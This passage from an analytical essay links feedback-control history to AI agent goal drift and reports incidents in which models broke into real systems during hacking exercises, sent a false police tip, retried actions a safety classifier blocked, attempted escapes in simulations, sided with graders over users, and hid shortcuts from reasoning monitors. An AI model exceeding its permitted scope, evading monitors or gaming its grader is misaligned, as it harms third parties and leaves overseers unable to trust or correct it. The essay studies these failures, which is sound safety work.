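Arike and colleagues then kept the incoming messages but replaced the agent's own replies with random strings. An agent that only copied its record would produce more random strings and make no trades. Drift increased with the number of random replies, which suggests that agents partly continue the pattern of their own past behaviour. The researchers called this evidence only suggestive, because most of the correlations behind it were not statistically significant.

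If they are right, a steady record of good behaviour is weak evidence that an agent is regulating, meaning that it acts on the present error. An agent that continues the pattern of its past actions would behave identically for as long as the right action stays the same. We therefore can't tell which kind of agent we have from thirty quarters of buying profitable stocks, but we can by changing its goal and checking whether its actions change to suit.

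*Feedback Loops With Language Models Drive In-Context Reward Hacking* (Pan et al., 2024) showed that a model's outputs can feed back and make its side effects worse. In one experiment, a model wrote social media posts to increase engagement, with its earlier posts included as context for each new one. Both engagement and toxicity rose over the rounds. The model was not trained during the experiment, so the effect came entirely from this feedback loop.

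In Pan and colleagues' loop, more controversial posts got more engagement, which pushed the loop along. Later work suggests that the record alone can cause drift. When Arike and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet a record that GPT-4o mini had produced, Sonnet bought some of the wrong stocks, which it had never done when continuing its own record. GPT-4o mini drifted less when it continued Sonnet's record. Most of the individual differences were not statistically significant, though.

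Menon and colleagues found a clearer effect in some newer models. They took a run in which GPT-4o mini had drifted for 30 quarters and let each model continue it for ten more. Qwen3 and the non-reasoning Gemini generally drifted further. Only GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.1 consistently returned to the goal. Because all the trials continued the same run, they show that a record of drift can lead a newer model to drift too, but not how often that would happen.

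In another experiment, the models took over after GPT-4o mini had failed to switch back from a 32-quarter temporary goal. Only GPT-5.1 consistently returned to zero drift within ten quarters. Most of the others put new money into the right stocks but kept the wrong ones they had inherited, which corrected the flow of investment but not the accumulated error. If a fund holds $100 million of the wrong stocks, sells nothing, and puts $10 million a quarter into the right ones, half its money will still be in the wrong stocks after ten quarters.

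Prompt wording also explains some of this. In the pressure experiment, GPT-5-mini recovered fully only when the prompt stated that the budget to be used included stocks the fund already held. That sentence made little or no difference for most of the other models.

### Which way agents drift

Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) found in *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* that coding agents often drift more from one instruction than from its opposite. If they drifted because they forgot their instructions, they should drift about equally from both. The agents received 12 programming requests in random order and one constraint to follow throughout. In one condition they had to export raw user records, and in the other they had to anonymise them. In both conditions, the code contained planted comments with arguments against the constraint. GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku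 4.5 and Grok Code Fast 1 each made ten runs per condition, and a program checked the code they wrote for violations.

Without the planted comments, GPT-5 mini followed the rule to export raw records. When the comments were present, it broke that rule almost every time, but it almost never broke the opposite rule. In a payment service where the constraint favoured speed over repeated security checks, it was violating the constraint in every run by the ninth request. Haiku 4.5 also drifted towards privacy under pressure. Grok Code Fast 1 drifted the other way and exported raw records when it was supposed to protect them.

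Some of these violations may be reasonable responses to new information. The most severe comments included a compliance notice that banned raw exports immediately, on the grounds that auditors had flagged raw personal data as a critical problem and the company could face major fines. An agent that complies is following what looks like a newer order from someone with more authority. But the comments were fake, and an attacker who can edit the code could add similar ones. In control terms, anyone who can edit the plant (the code) can also change the set point (the agent's goal).

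Holding to a goal can also be bad behaviour. In a second environment, Menon and colleagues told agents to rank insured patients ahead of uninsured ones in an emergency-room queue, where critical patients had a 20% chance of dying at each step. Most of the newer models kept to the rule, and most returned to it even after inheriting a record of actions that broke it. These models scored well on goal drift by letting uninsured patients wait, however ill they were. The experiment used only five seeds. Recovery may have been easier than in the portfolio task because sorting a queue is simpler.

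A model can also miss a goal because the task is too hard for it. Everitt and colleagues tried to separate ability from effort in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025). They tested models on the parts of a task and used the results to predict how well each model would do on the whole task if it fully used its abilities. They then compared the prediction with the model's actual performance. If the predicted success rate is 80% and the model succeeds 60% of the time, it is falling short of what it can do.

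Most of the tested models, from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, were not fully goal-directed in this sense. Their goal-directedness was fairly consistent across tasks, and prompts that urged them to try harder had only a moderate effect, so clearer or more forceful prompts probably won't make them fully goal-directed. But the prediction of how well a model should perform assumes that combining the parts of a task is not itself difficult. Where it is, some of the apparent lack of effort is a lack of ability.

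### Is there a restoring force?

Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, propose that drift settles at a stable level, as if something were pulling the model back. They had small open models rewrite a passage over eight turns under fixed constraints, while the user made increasingly contrary requests. At each turn they measured the divergence between the model's probabilities for the next tokens and those of GPT-4.1, a stronger model that served as the reference. They then fitted a straight line:

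> change in divergence = a + b × current divergence

A negative slope b means that high divergence tends to fall, which they interpret as a restoring force. For Llama 3.1 70B, b was −1.05.

But pure noise would give almost exactly this result. Suppose the divergence at each turn is an independent random draw around a fixed average. An ordinary value will usually follow an unusually high one, so the expected change cancels the whole deviation. The fitted line then has a slope of −1 and explains half of the variance. For Llama 3.1 70B, the line explained 49%. A slow restoring force would give a slope between 0 and −1, because part of each deviation would carry over to the next turn.

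In another fit, for Llama 3.1 8B with reminders of the goal, b was −2.44. Taken literally, this means each deviation would lead to one 1.44 times as large on the opposite side, a growing oscillation like that of the badly controlled shower. More likely, eight turns are too few to fit a line reliably. The data are evidence against the idea that drift always grows during a conversation, at least over eight turns, but they don't show that the model corrects itself.

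The reminders are more promising. In simulated customer-service conversations, Dongre and colleagues corrected the model from outside by restating the goal at the fourth and seventh turns. Average divergence fell by 6% to 12%, and another model's ratings of how well the replies fitted the goal rose by 16% to 27%.

### Steering from outside

Shen, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems*, trained a second model to decide when an agent needs correcting. It works in two stages:

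1. At each step, the steering model reads the goal and the agent's record, and makes a quick yes-or-no judgement about whether to intervene.
2. If the answer is yes, it reasons at more length and writes an intervention. The agent then continues.

Shen and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a policy to intervene in an agent's work. They restarted tasks from intermediate points and compared the final answers with and without an intervention. The training favoured interventions that improved the answer, and left the working agent's weights fixed.

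The working agent, Qwen2.5-7B, searched for answers to questions from seven test sets. Without steering, its average score, which measures the overlap between its answer and the correct one, was 42.70. The trained steering model raised the score to 49.36, averaging slightly less than one intervention per task. Before training, the same steering model added only 1.84 points.

Frequent correction by a poor supervisor can be worse than none. In a system of five cooperating agents, steering by an untrained model at every handoff lowered the score from 42.49 to 35.34 and raised turns per task from 9.2 to 24.1. Steering by the trained model at the same handoffs raised the score to 47.83. The untrained result is loosely like turning up the gain on a bad controller, although the harm may have come from bad advice rather than from how often it was given.

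Shen and colleagues scored final answers, not drift. They also used a stronger model, Qwen3-8B, to steer the agent, so some of the gain may come from better ideas about what to search for. The experiment shows that outside supervision can help a small agent finish its task, but it is weaker evidence that the agent was failing because it had drifted from its goal.

### One model, several harnesses

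A harness can restate the goal and check progress. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested how much the harness matters by running three models in three harnesses on the same 100 coding tasks. The minimal harness could not retry failed tool calls or shorten a long record. The improved harness could do both. The full harness also checked the agent's work at each step, looked for drift every five steps, detected repeated actions and could return to an earlier state. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved, averaged over two runs.

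| Model | Minimal harness | Improved harness | Full harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5 | 56.5 | 65.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0 | 58.5 | 63.5 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0 | 59.0 | 60.5 |

Zhang and colleagues found that changing the harness moved a model's score by 8.5 to 13 points, while changing the model within one harness moved it by 2.5 to 5. The variance due to the harness was 7.8 times the variance due to the model. That ratio depends heavily on the study's design, because they picked models with similar scores on a public leaderboard and deliberately chose harnesses that differed. With a much weaker model in the set, the model could easily have accounted for more of the variance than the harness.

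They also report that changing the harness changed which of two models scored higher in six of nine comparisons. Two of those reversals, between GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.6, depend on a half-point gap under the improved harness, or one solved task in 200 attempts. The gains from a better harness are much larger and appear for all three models, so they are more convincing than the reversals.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the harness is the controller and the model is an open-loop policy inside it. Calling the harness the controller is reasonable for retries and rollback, which are feedback that the harness provides. But a model that reads a failed test and changes its repair is responding to feedback, even in a minimal harness, so it isn't open-loop. The experiment doesn't show whether the model or the harness does more of the correcting, since every score came from the two together. It does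 imply that a drift or stability result for a model in one harness may not hold in another.

### Keeping a quantity within limits

More profit is always better for a simulated fund, so the trading tests can't show whether a model will stop once it has enough. Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) tested this in *BioBlue* with four tasks, two of which are close to thermostat problems. They ran two models on each task in ten trials of 100 steps.

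In the harder of the two, the model has to look after two internal quantities, comparable to an animal's hunger and thirst. One step goes as follows:

1. The model reads the current level of both quantities.
2. It replies with two whole numbers, the amounts it will consume for each. Zero is allowed but negative numbers are not.
3. The simulation adds the amounts consumed, plus a random change to each quantity.
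4. The model receives a separate reward for each quantity. The reward is best near the target and gets worse on both sides, except that small deviations carry no penalty.

Food is unlimited and the two quantities are independent. A very simple regulator would do well by consuming the shortfall when a level is below its target and nothing when it is above. Overshooting is harmful because the model can't undo consumption and has to wait for the random changes to bring the level down.

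Both models largely succeeded with one quantity, but they often failed with two after doing well at first. They consumed far too much for one of the quantities, even as the rewards got worse. One model began to increase its consumption at each step. Sometimes a model also stopped correcting the other quantity. Once a model had gone wrong, it usually didn't recover, although the context window was far from full.

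The other two tasks gave mixed results. In one, two models had to harvest a crop that grows back faster when more of it is left. One harvested too much, though it never exhausted the crop, and the other harvested too little, which is the opposite of runaway maximisation.

In the last task, a model could collect up to ten units a step, divided between two objectives. Each further unit for an objective earned less than the one before, so balancing the two earned more than favoring one. For example, if the reward for each objective were the square root of its total, 100 units would earn about 14.1 if split evenly and 10 if all went to one objective. Yet both models often put everything into one objective. Adding a sentence to the prompt explaining that balance is beneficial improved the results a lot, but some runs still started out balanced and then failed.

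Pihlakas and Kuriakose say these failures resemble a runaway optimiser. *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*, a post about the experiments by Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta, offers several explanations. Models may fall back on maximising when uncertain, perhaps because of how they were trained with reinforcement learning. Or they may increasingly imitate their own recent actions, which the post calls "self-imitation drift".

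Self-imitation seems the better-supported explanation, given what Arike and colleagues found with gibberish replies. It fits both the failures that appear after a good start and the pointless oscillations in these tasks. It could also explain the accelerating consumption if the model was continuing a rising sequence of numbers. A simple test would be to show the model the same two levels without the history. If it then chose sensible amounts, the history would be the problem.

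The prompts are another possible cause, since all of them ended by telling the model to "optimise for the best rewards". The best rewards came from staying near the target, so this instruction can't be the whole explanation, but its wording might prompt a model to imitate the maximisers it has read about. Pihlakas and colleagues ask what would happen with different prompts, or with no rewards shown.

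They also distrust averages over many runs, because each run fails at a different step and on a different quantity. That is a good reason to publish individual logs, as they do, but it doesn't justify leaving out the number of failed trials, which neither publication gives. Most of the work took place at a hackathon in early 2025, with two models from that time. The 2025 models did much better in the trading test, so these results are a reason to run the tasks again but don't show how current models perform.

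### Does training by reward produce a reward-seeker?

A frozen policy needs no reward to act, but it could still choose actions by predicting what would have earned reward in training. Alex Turner argued in *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target* (2022) that we shouldn't assume it works this way. In policy gradient training, the algorithm uses the reward to update the network's weights, which strengthens whatever computation led to the rewarded action. The policy doesn't have to represent reward for this to happen.

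Suppose the can-collecting robot gets its reward from a counter on the bin. Tampering with the counter would earn far more reward than collecting cans. But if the robot never happens to tamper during training, no update will reinforce tampering, however large the reward would have been. The robot may instead learn to head for cans, or for the sound of cans hitting the bin. In Turner's account, reward shapes the policy, as a chisel would, without becoming the policy's goal.

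This is a strong argument against treating reward as the goal by definition. It doesn't rule out **reward-seeking**, which means choosing actions because they are expected to score well with the grader rather than because they serve the task. If a policy tries that strategy during training and it increases reward, the same updates will strengthen it. Language models are more likely than the robot to try it, because they are trained on text about tests, graders and rewards before reinforcement learning begins. A coding model that starts by working out what the tests check may well score higher than one that works only from the user's request.

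Reward-seeking is hard to observe because the action that earns a high grade is usually also the one that helps the user. Højmark and colleagues separated the two in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (July 2026). They took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of one reinforcement learning run that had no safety training. They taught each version that its grader would reward one behaviour and that its users or developers wanted another, then observed which behaviour it chose. Later versions were more likely to choose the behaviour they had been taught the grader would reward.

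That is direct evidence that training by reward can make a model more responsive to what it believes its grader wants. It fits Turner's account of how reward acts on a policy, but it counts against treating that account as reassurance that reward-seeking wouldn't develop. One run can't show how common the effect is, and safety training might reduce it. A model can also side with the grader more often without having reward as its only goal. An agent with this trait could still correct its mistakes competently during a task, but it would aim for what it expected a grader to accept.

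*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., December 2026) presents a mathematical framework for when such traits spread. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of compute, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as reward-seeking.

Suppose a training run has 10,000 updates, split evenly among its environments. With ten environments, a trick that works in only one of them can be reinforced at most 1,000 times. With 1,000 environments, it can be reinforced at most ten times. The strategy "work out what the grader is checking" can be useful in every environment, so it can be reinforced up to 10,000 times in either case. So can "do what the user asked", provided that the graders reward it. Which of these two strategies is reinforced more depends on how often the graders reward work that a user wouldn't want.

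## Reports from systems in use

On 15 November 1967 an X-15 rocket plane broke up over California, killing its pilot, Michael Adams. The accident is an early case involving a self-adjusting controller, as the plane's flight control system changed its own gain during flight. Reports from 2026 on AI agents raise some of the same questions, though most of the failures they describe happened in tests connected to real systems.

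### A flight controller that set its own gain

An X-15 climbed from thick air almost into space and came back a few minutes later. A tail movement that hardly turned the aircraft at the top of the climb could tear it apart lower down, so no single gain worked for the whole flight. Honeywell's MH-96 system adjusted the gain during flight, raising it until the control surfaces began to oscillate slightly and lowering it if the oscillation got too strong.

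According to NASA's records, an electrical disturbance during the climb degraded the controls and added to Adams's workload. The aircraft drifted off its heading near its peak altitude of 266,000 feet and went into a spin at about five times the speed of sound. Adams came out of the spin at about 118,000 feet, upside down and diving, but with enough height to recover. The MH-96 then began to oscillate, which kept it from lowering the gain as the air thickened. The pitching grew until the forces passed 15 g, and the aircraft broke up near 65,000 feet.

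Feedback theory explains the last part well. Each movement of the tail has more effect in thicker air, so the gain of the whole loop rises even if the controller's gain stays the same. The theory doesn't explain why the aircraft began to spin. A NASA and Air Force board attributed the loss of control to distraction, a misread instrument and possibly vertigo. Ground controllers couldn't warn Adams because they had no display of the aircraft's heading. The board's two main recommendations were to give ground controllers a heading display and to screen pilots for vertigo, and neither concerned the adaptive controller.

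The same aircraft had returned from 64 earlier flights with the same system. That record was good evidence about ordinary flights, but it provided little evidence about a steep dive straight after a spin.

### The part of the plant that the designer left out

By 1982 theorists had proved that several adaptive controllers were stable, assuming that the designer knew the form of the plant and lacked only its coefficients. That year, in *Robustness of Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, Charles Rohrs, Lena Valavani and colleagues analysed what happens if the plant also has fast behaviour that the designer ignored, as every real plant does.

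In their best-known example, the designer assumes a plant that approaches its new value with a time constant of one second. The real plant has an extra stage that seems harmless because it reacts about fifteen times faster. Negative feedback would keep the assumed plant stable at any gain, but the real one becomes unstable at a gain of about 17.

An engineer who set the gain at 3 would never notice the difference, but an adaptive controller may not stay at 3. Its rule changes the gain in proportion to the error multiplied by the measured output. If a small vibration disturbs the measurement, it appears in both the error and the output, so their product doesn't average out to zero and the gain slowly rises. Raising the gain doesn't remove the vibration, so the gain keeps rising until it passes 17 and the swings grow.

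The controllers that Rohrs and colleagues analysed used different rules from the MH-96, so their result doesn't establish what caused the X-15 accident. The weakness they identified is more general. A rule that adapts whenever there is error keeps adapting even when that can't reduce the error. Engineers later added limits on the gain and rules that stop adaptation when the error is no larger than the expected noise.

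### Four break-ins

In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic investigated four cases in which its models gained access to real systems without permission. All four began as exercises in which an agent has to find a hidden piece of data, called the flag, on a practice network. The prompts told the agents they had no internet access. An outside partner had built the environments, and a misconfiguration left them connected to the internet.

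| Model | What went wrong with the exercise | What the model did | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | There may have been no solution within its scope | Published a malicious software package, which 15 outside systems installed, and entered a company's database | The session timed out |
| Internal research model | The target machine shut down after 24 hours | Broke into an unrelated system | The model recognised a real company and stopped |
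| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | The model failed to find the flag in about 1,800 actions | Attacked a real company with nearly the same name as the fictional target | The company's system stopped responding |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | The model accidentally made its own target unreachable | Entered a third party's machine and read one person's details | The model used up its token budget |

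In at least three of the four cases, the agent was failing at its task when it went outside the exercise. This resembles the adaptive controller with an error it can't remove, but only loosely, because the agent changed its plan while its weights stayed the same.

Anthropic first described three of these cases in July, in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). At the time, it thought they were closer to operational failures, because the models had repeatedly written that the internet they could see was simulated. In September it withdrew that diagnosis and wrote that it shouldn't have inferred the models' beliefs from their statements alone.

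### What would have made them stop

When one route failed, these agents tried others, which looks like outcome-regulated behaviour. Anthropic also tested Mythos 5 with a classifier that blocks dangerous actions, and when an action was blocked, the model often tried a similar one. A cruise control opens the throttle on a hill to maintain speed, and a feedback loop that regulates only its result will compensate for a restriction in much the same way.

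The stricter 1943 definition, in which the remaining error controls the behaviour, fits less well. A torpedo gets a continuous signal of how far off course it is, whereas an agent looking for a flag mostly learns that it hasn't found it yet.

Rosenblueth and Wiener's car chase is more useful here because an observer could tell the two cars apart only by varying the circumstances. Anthropic did something similar when it went back to points in the original records, edited the model's most recent input, and let the model continue many times.

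When Mythos 5 was about to commit to its plan, stronger signs that the internet was real raised the share of replays in which it acknowledged that the target might be real from about 11% to 88%. These signs hardly changed what it did, and it went ahead in about 45% of replays either way. It abandoned that route only when a line in the tool output explicitly stated that the system was live and not a replica, and even then it looked for a simulated alternative in 22% of replays.

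Opus 4.7 had already identified the company as real, and further evidence of this barely changed how often it engaged the company's system (67% of replays, compared with 69% without the evidence). Information about permission had a much larger effect. A notice that access was not permitted lowered the rate to 23%, and in nearly all the remaining cases the model read without changing anything. An explicit prohibition from the operator lowered the rate to zero.

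When Anthropic added an instruction that the internal research model could end a broken task without penalty, the model quit in every replay within four turns of finding that its target was gone. The early version of Opus 4.6 had tried to quit eight times during its incident, but a fault in the harness made the command fail.

A machine that aimed only to get the flag would have no use for permission to quit. I think the agents' behaviour was outcome-regulated, but the outcome may have been something like "end this task in an acceptable way", which usually meant getting the flag. We can't tell from these replays whether "acceptable" meant acceptable to a user or to a grader. The reward-seeking experiments were designed to test that distinction.

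### Bad judgement or bad habits

An alternative explanation is that the models misjudged where they were. Anthropic showed fresh copies of the same model the tool outputs from the Mythos 5 incident, one at a time and without the history. The copies classified 79% of the outputs as signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly labelled them that way in about 1% of its actions. The model could therefore interpret the evidence, but the history somehow kept it from doing so.

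Anthropic calls this biased reasoning and suspects that the model's own momentum contributed. It tested this by inserting a reminder that only systems named in the task were in scope. Mythos 5 stopped in 90% of replays when the reminder was the last thing in the record, in 55% when one turn of its own activity followed the reminder, and in 40% when three turns did. Unlike a thermostat, which keeps its setting, an agent may need its task restated. By this measure, the interval of 20 to 50 steps that Wang and colleagues suggest looks much too long, at least for an agent already on the wrong course.

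Poor judgement is a fair description of what happened, but it doesn't explain the cause. One possible cause is training, much of which takes place on imitation websites and computers, where a model that concludes "this is a simulation" is right. Mythos 5 may have learned to assume this and then applied the assumption in a setting where it was false, like the pendulum policy that learned on a frictionless model.

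The evidence for this is mixed. Anthropic found training episodes in which Mythos 5 excused reckless or dishonest acts on the grounds that the setting was fake. In the groups of tasks where these episodes were concentrated, their rate fell from 0.65% early in training to 0.14% late. If training had been rewarding the habit, the rate should have risen. Anthropic found no single root cause.

A more informative comparison is between two training runs that continued from the same partly trained model, one of which included more tasks designed to teach appropriate limits. In some of these tasks, a legitimate obstacle makes success impossible, and the model earns reward only by accepting failure. On a scale where 10 is the most biased reasoning, the starting model averaged about 5.2, compared with 2.8 for the version trained on more of these tasks and 4.1 for the released Mythos 5. Anthropic had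 left early versions of such tasks out of the released model's training, partly because it worried that they made the model lazy, and now considers that decision a mistake.

The two explanations are compatible with each other and with the feedback account. "It kept adjusting until it got a result" describes the action loop, and the training comparison suggests how developers could make a policy that adjusts less recklessly. With only the feedback account, Anthropic would not have known which tasks to add.

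### How often, and who was looking

The four incidents consisted of seven runs. Anthropic found three of them in a search of about 141,000 records, but that search missed a group that also had internet access. It then scanned 481 million records and found no further case as severe. Dividing seven by 481 million would give a misleadingly low rate, because most of those runs didn't combine a hacking task, an open connection and an exercise that had gone wrong.

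Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) gives a more useful denominator of 43 runs, all on one hacking exercise. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, ran Mythos 5 on the exercise with internet access deliberately switched on. In nine runs (21%), the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people or organisations. If the runs were independent, the true rate for this test could plausibly be anywhere from 11% to 35%. These figures cover only this exercise, with the model's usual cyber safeguards off.

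A single incident can make a system look safer or more dangerous than it is. Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies* quotes Anthropic's warning in July that the incidents were isolated and "not part of a controlled, experimental comparison". In the same passage, Anthropic noted that one model had recognised a real target and stopped unprompted, which was the behaviour Anthropic most wanted to see. But when Anthropic later replayed that moment, the model backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of attempts. If it had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping in every ten actions, it would have stopped within a hundred actions 43% of the time, but if the chances were not independent, it might have gone on indefinitely.

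Anthropic also built simulated versions of the incidents to compare models. In the hacking scenario, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for the newer Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. In every harmful run, the model had written that the people or the systems were fake, which was true in these simulations, so the rates are hard to apply to real settings. In the scenario about escaping from a restricted environment, Sonnet 4.6 made an attempt in 70% of runs and Mythos 5 in 59%, which contradicts Anthropic's summary that Mythos 5 did worst in all the replications.

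Anthropic is investigating its own products here, and it relied heavily on language models to classify the results. It has signed an agreement giving METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, wide access for a separate investigation. Until other investigators have published as much, the public record will contain mostly the failures that a company looked for, found and chose to describe, so a company that searched less thoroughly would appear to have a better record.

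### A false tip, and 72 days

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes milder cases, in which Claude used a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms, reached data behind a fee or an access token, or got around the limits of its web-reading tool. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal. According to a Korean summary, PyTorchKR's *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026), most of these cases were what Anthropic calls "persistence", in which a model that couldn't finish a task as given worked around the restriction instead of stopping. The detailed examples came from ordinary work such as web searches and data collection, so the pattern can occur outside hacking exercises.

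The best-known case from that account doesn't fit the pattern. Anthropic had told Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On 18 July it reached a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder and submitted a false tip claiming to have seen someone near the scene. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation that the instructions forbade destructive actions but "did not rule out form submissions".

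Haiku did what the task literally asked for, on a page where any sensible person would have seen that it shouldn't. A vague instruction and poor judgement about context are enough to explain this. Haiku met no obstacle and didn't have to try a second route, so outcome regulation adds nothing to the explanation.

Feedback is a better way to think about the people supervising the model. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that Anthropic found the tip in its test logs on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it. Anthropic told the police on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*. Nearly nine tenths of that 81-day delay passed before Anthropic found the tip. The police, who called the delay "unacceptable", might have noticed the tip themselves, but its notification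 had gone to spam.

This delay had a simpler effect than the late corrections that make a shower swing between hot and cold. The run had ended long before anyone looked at it, so the supervisory loop was open for any single run, and supervision could change only later runs. The hacking runs lasted between 10 and 34 hours of active work, and about fifty of the longest could finish one after another in 72 days. Nobody could react during a run because nobody had yet received the measurement, whereas Wiener had worried about people reacting too slowly to machines that act fast.

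Other feedback loops varied in speed. The public repository removed Mythos 5's malicious package in less than an hour, although 15 systems had installed it by then. Anthropic found the January 2026 Opus 4.6 break-in in August. It has since added monitors that can halt a run in progress, and it switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. Unlike monitoring, disconnecting the agents limits the damage even if nobody is watching.

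### A penalty on the thermometer

A measurement that arrives promptly can also mislead supervisors. Many language models write out their reasoning before they act, and developers read it for signs of cheating. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to this written reasoning. A shortcut here is a way to get a good grade without doing the task as intended, such as writing code that passes the tests but doesn't work.

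The figures come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). Over the run, language associated with such shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features associated with them became 26% more common in its solutions. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end.

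If the 26% rise reflects the number of shortcuts, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start, there were 126 by the end. Of the first 100, 11 were silent and 89 were openly discussed. Of the 126, 46 were silent and 80 were openly discussed. By this rough calculation, silent shortcuts quadrupled, but someone who counted only the suspicious words would conclude that the problem had shrunk by more than half.

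The penalty changed the model's written reasoning but left the shortcuts it was meant to reveal largely unchanged. A model can lower a penalty on what it writes by taking fewer shortcuts, which may reduce its reward on the task, or by leaving them out of its reasoning, which has little effect on that reward. Training strengthens whichever works. The worker at the nitroglycerin factory similarly changed only the reading by holding the thermometer under the cold tap, though the worker presumably thought from the start that this was what the instruction meant. Training can produce this result even if the model never intended to hide anything.

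Unlike the break-ins, this case can be compared with a similar run, in which the reasoning was no longer an input to the penalty. In that run, the model's mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty reduced the mentions, but it doesn't show that the penalty also caused the 26% rise, since ordinary training by reward can increase shortcuts too. The run was small, and Google used no part of it in a released model.

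A model's written reasoning can mislead a monitor even when nobody has penalised that reasoning. Anthropic tested one of its monitors on the records of the break-ins. The monitor flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's repeated statements that everything was simulated misled the monitor too. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left only the actions and their results, the monitor flagged about 50%. But removing the reasoning would have hidden the internal research model's incident, which the monitor caught only because the model had written about the harm it caused. A developer could run the monitor both with and without the reasoning and investigate whatever either version flags, though this would produce more false alarms.

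## Do historical framings help or mislead AI safety work?

Several framings from the history of control still shape advice on building and supervising AI agents. One comes from Wiener's *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), a *Science* article he adapted from a lecture.

### Wiener's warning of 1960

Wiener wanted to refute the common belief that a machine can produce only what people have put into it and will therefore always stay under their control. His main evidence was a draughts program. It gave numerical weights to features of a position, such as the number of pieces won and how freely the remaining pieces could move, and chose the play with the highest total. It periodically stopped playing and searched its record of past games for the weights that correlated best with winning. Wiener reported that after 10 to 20 hours of this, it could beat the person who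 had programmed it.

He then imagined a similar machine in charge of a push-button war. Nobody could train it on real wars, because fighting enough of them would probably wipe out humanity. It would have to learn from a war game, which needs scoring rules. If those rules didn't match what the country wanted, the machine might win "a nominal victory on points" while the country was destroyed.

His bottle factory is a less dramatic example. The owner programs it for maximum productivity and goes bankrupt with a huge stock of unsaleable bottles before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier.

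The factory had the wrong objective, and the owner found out late. Wiener took the second problem as seriously as the first. "Human action is a feedback action," he wrote, so a switch that would stop the machine is useless to someone who doesn't know it is time to press it. He compared this with locomotor ataxia, in which the muscles and motor nerves may be sound but the patient can't stand because the limbs send back no signals about their position.

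Much of this has held up well. The hidden flag in a hacking exercise works like points in a war game, and Claude Mythos 5 entered a real company's database while trying to get such a flag. For the 72 days before it found the false tip in its logs, Anthropic had the means to warn the Philadelphia police but lacked the information, as in ataxia. The practical lesson is to compare how long people need to notice a problem and stop the machine with how long the machine needs to do the harm, because a stop button only helps if the first time is shorter.

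Wiener's most famous advice is that people who use a machine they can't interrupt in time had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really ...". The advice suits the draughts program, where winning games remains the fixed standard for choosing the weights. It fits a trained policy less well, because training can produce an aim that differs from the one the developer rewarded.

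Suppose the factory owner avoids the mistake in Wiener's example and rewards profit. A bottle costs 50 cents to make and sells for a dollar, and in the training simulator every bottle sells. A policy that aims for profit therefore earns the same reward in training as one that aims to make as many bottles as possible. In a real market that buys 10,000 bottles a day, the first policy makes 10,000 and earns $5,000 a day, while the second makes 50,000 and loses $15,000 a day. The owner can therefore specify the right purpose and still go bankrupt if training produces the second policy.

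This worry is not only theoretical. In Højmark and colleagues' experiments on OpenAI's o3, later versions from the training run sided more with what they believed their grader wanted. Wiener came close to the point when he warned that designers would lose an effective understanding of a machine's "real tactical intentions". But he expected surprises in how a machine would pursue its purpose, and didn't discuss how it might acquire a different one. A developer who follows Wiener's 1960 article will check the reward, which is worth doing, but also needs to check what the policy learned from it.

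Another of Wiener's predictions has been less accurate so far. He compared intelligent machines to slaves, whose owners want them to be both clever and obedient, and argued that complete intelligence and complete subservience are incompatible. But in the simulated trading tests, the newer and more capable models generally followed their instructions better than the older ones. Those tests don't settle the matter, because no model had much to gain by disobeying.

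Some people now cite the article mainly for its age. Pessimists Archive's *The Original AI Doomer* describes Wiener as a forerunner of Geoffrey Hinton and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two prominent people who warn about AI. Wiener was warning about machines that learn and then act faster than people can follow. Few such machines existed for most of the years since, so his warning can look like a false alarm even if it was sound.

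### A missing science of agents?

Wang and colleagues want much more from cybernetics than a warning. They call it the missing science of AI agents and derive six design principles from six of its laws. Three of the principles are feedback, requisite variety and keeping the goal stable. The others are:

- **Black-box modelling.** An agent should treat documentation as a guess and test it with harmless commands before doing anything that matters.
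- **Second-order regulation.** An agent should watch its own reasoning as well as its surroundings, for instance to notice that it is going round in circles.
- **Context entropy.** An agent should keep a passage in its context only if the passage makes the right next action more likely.

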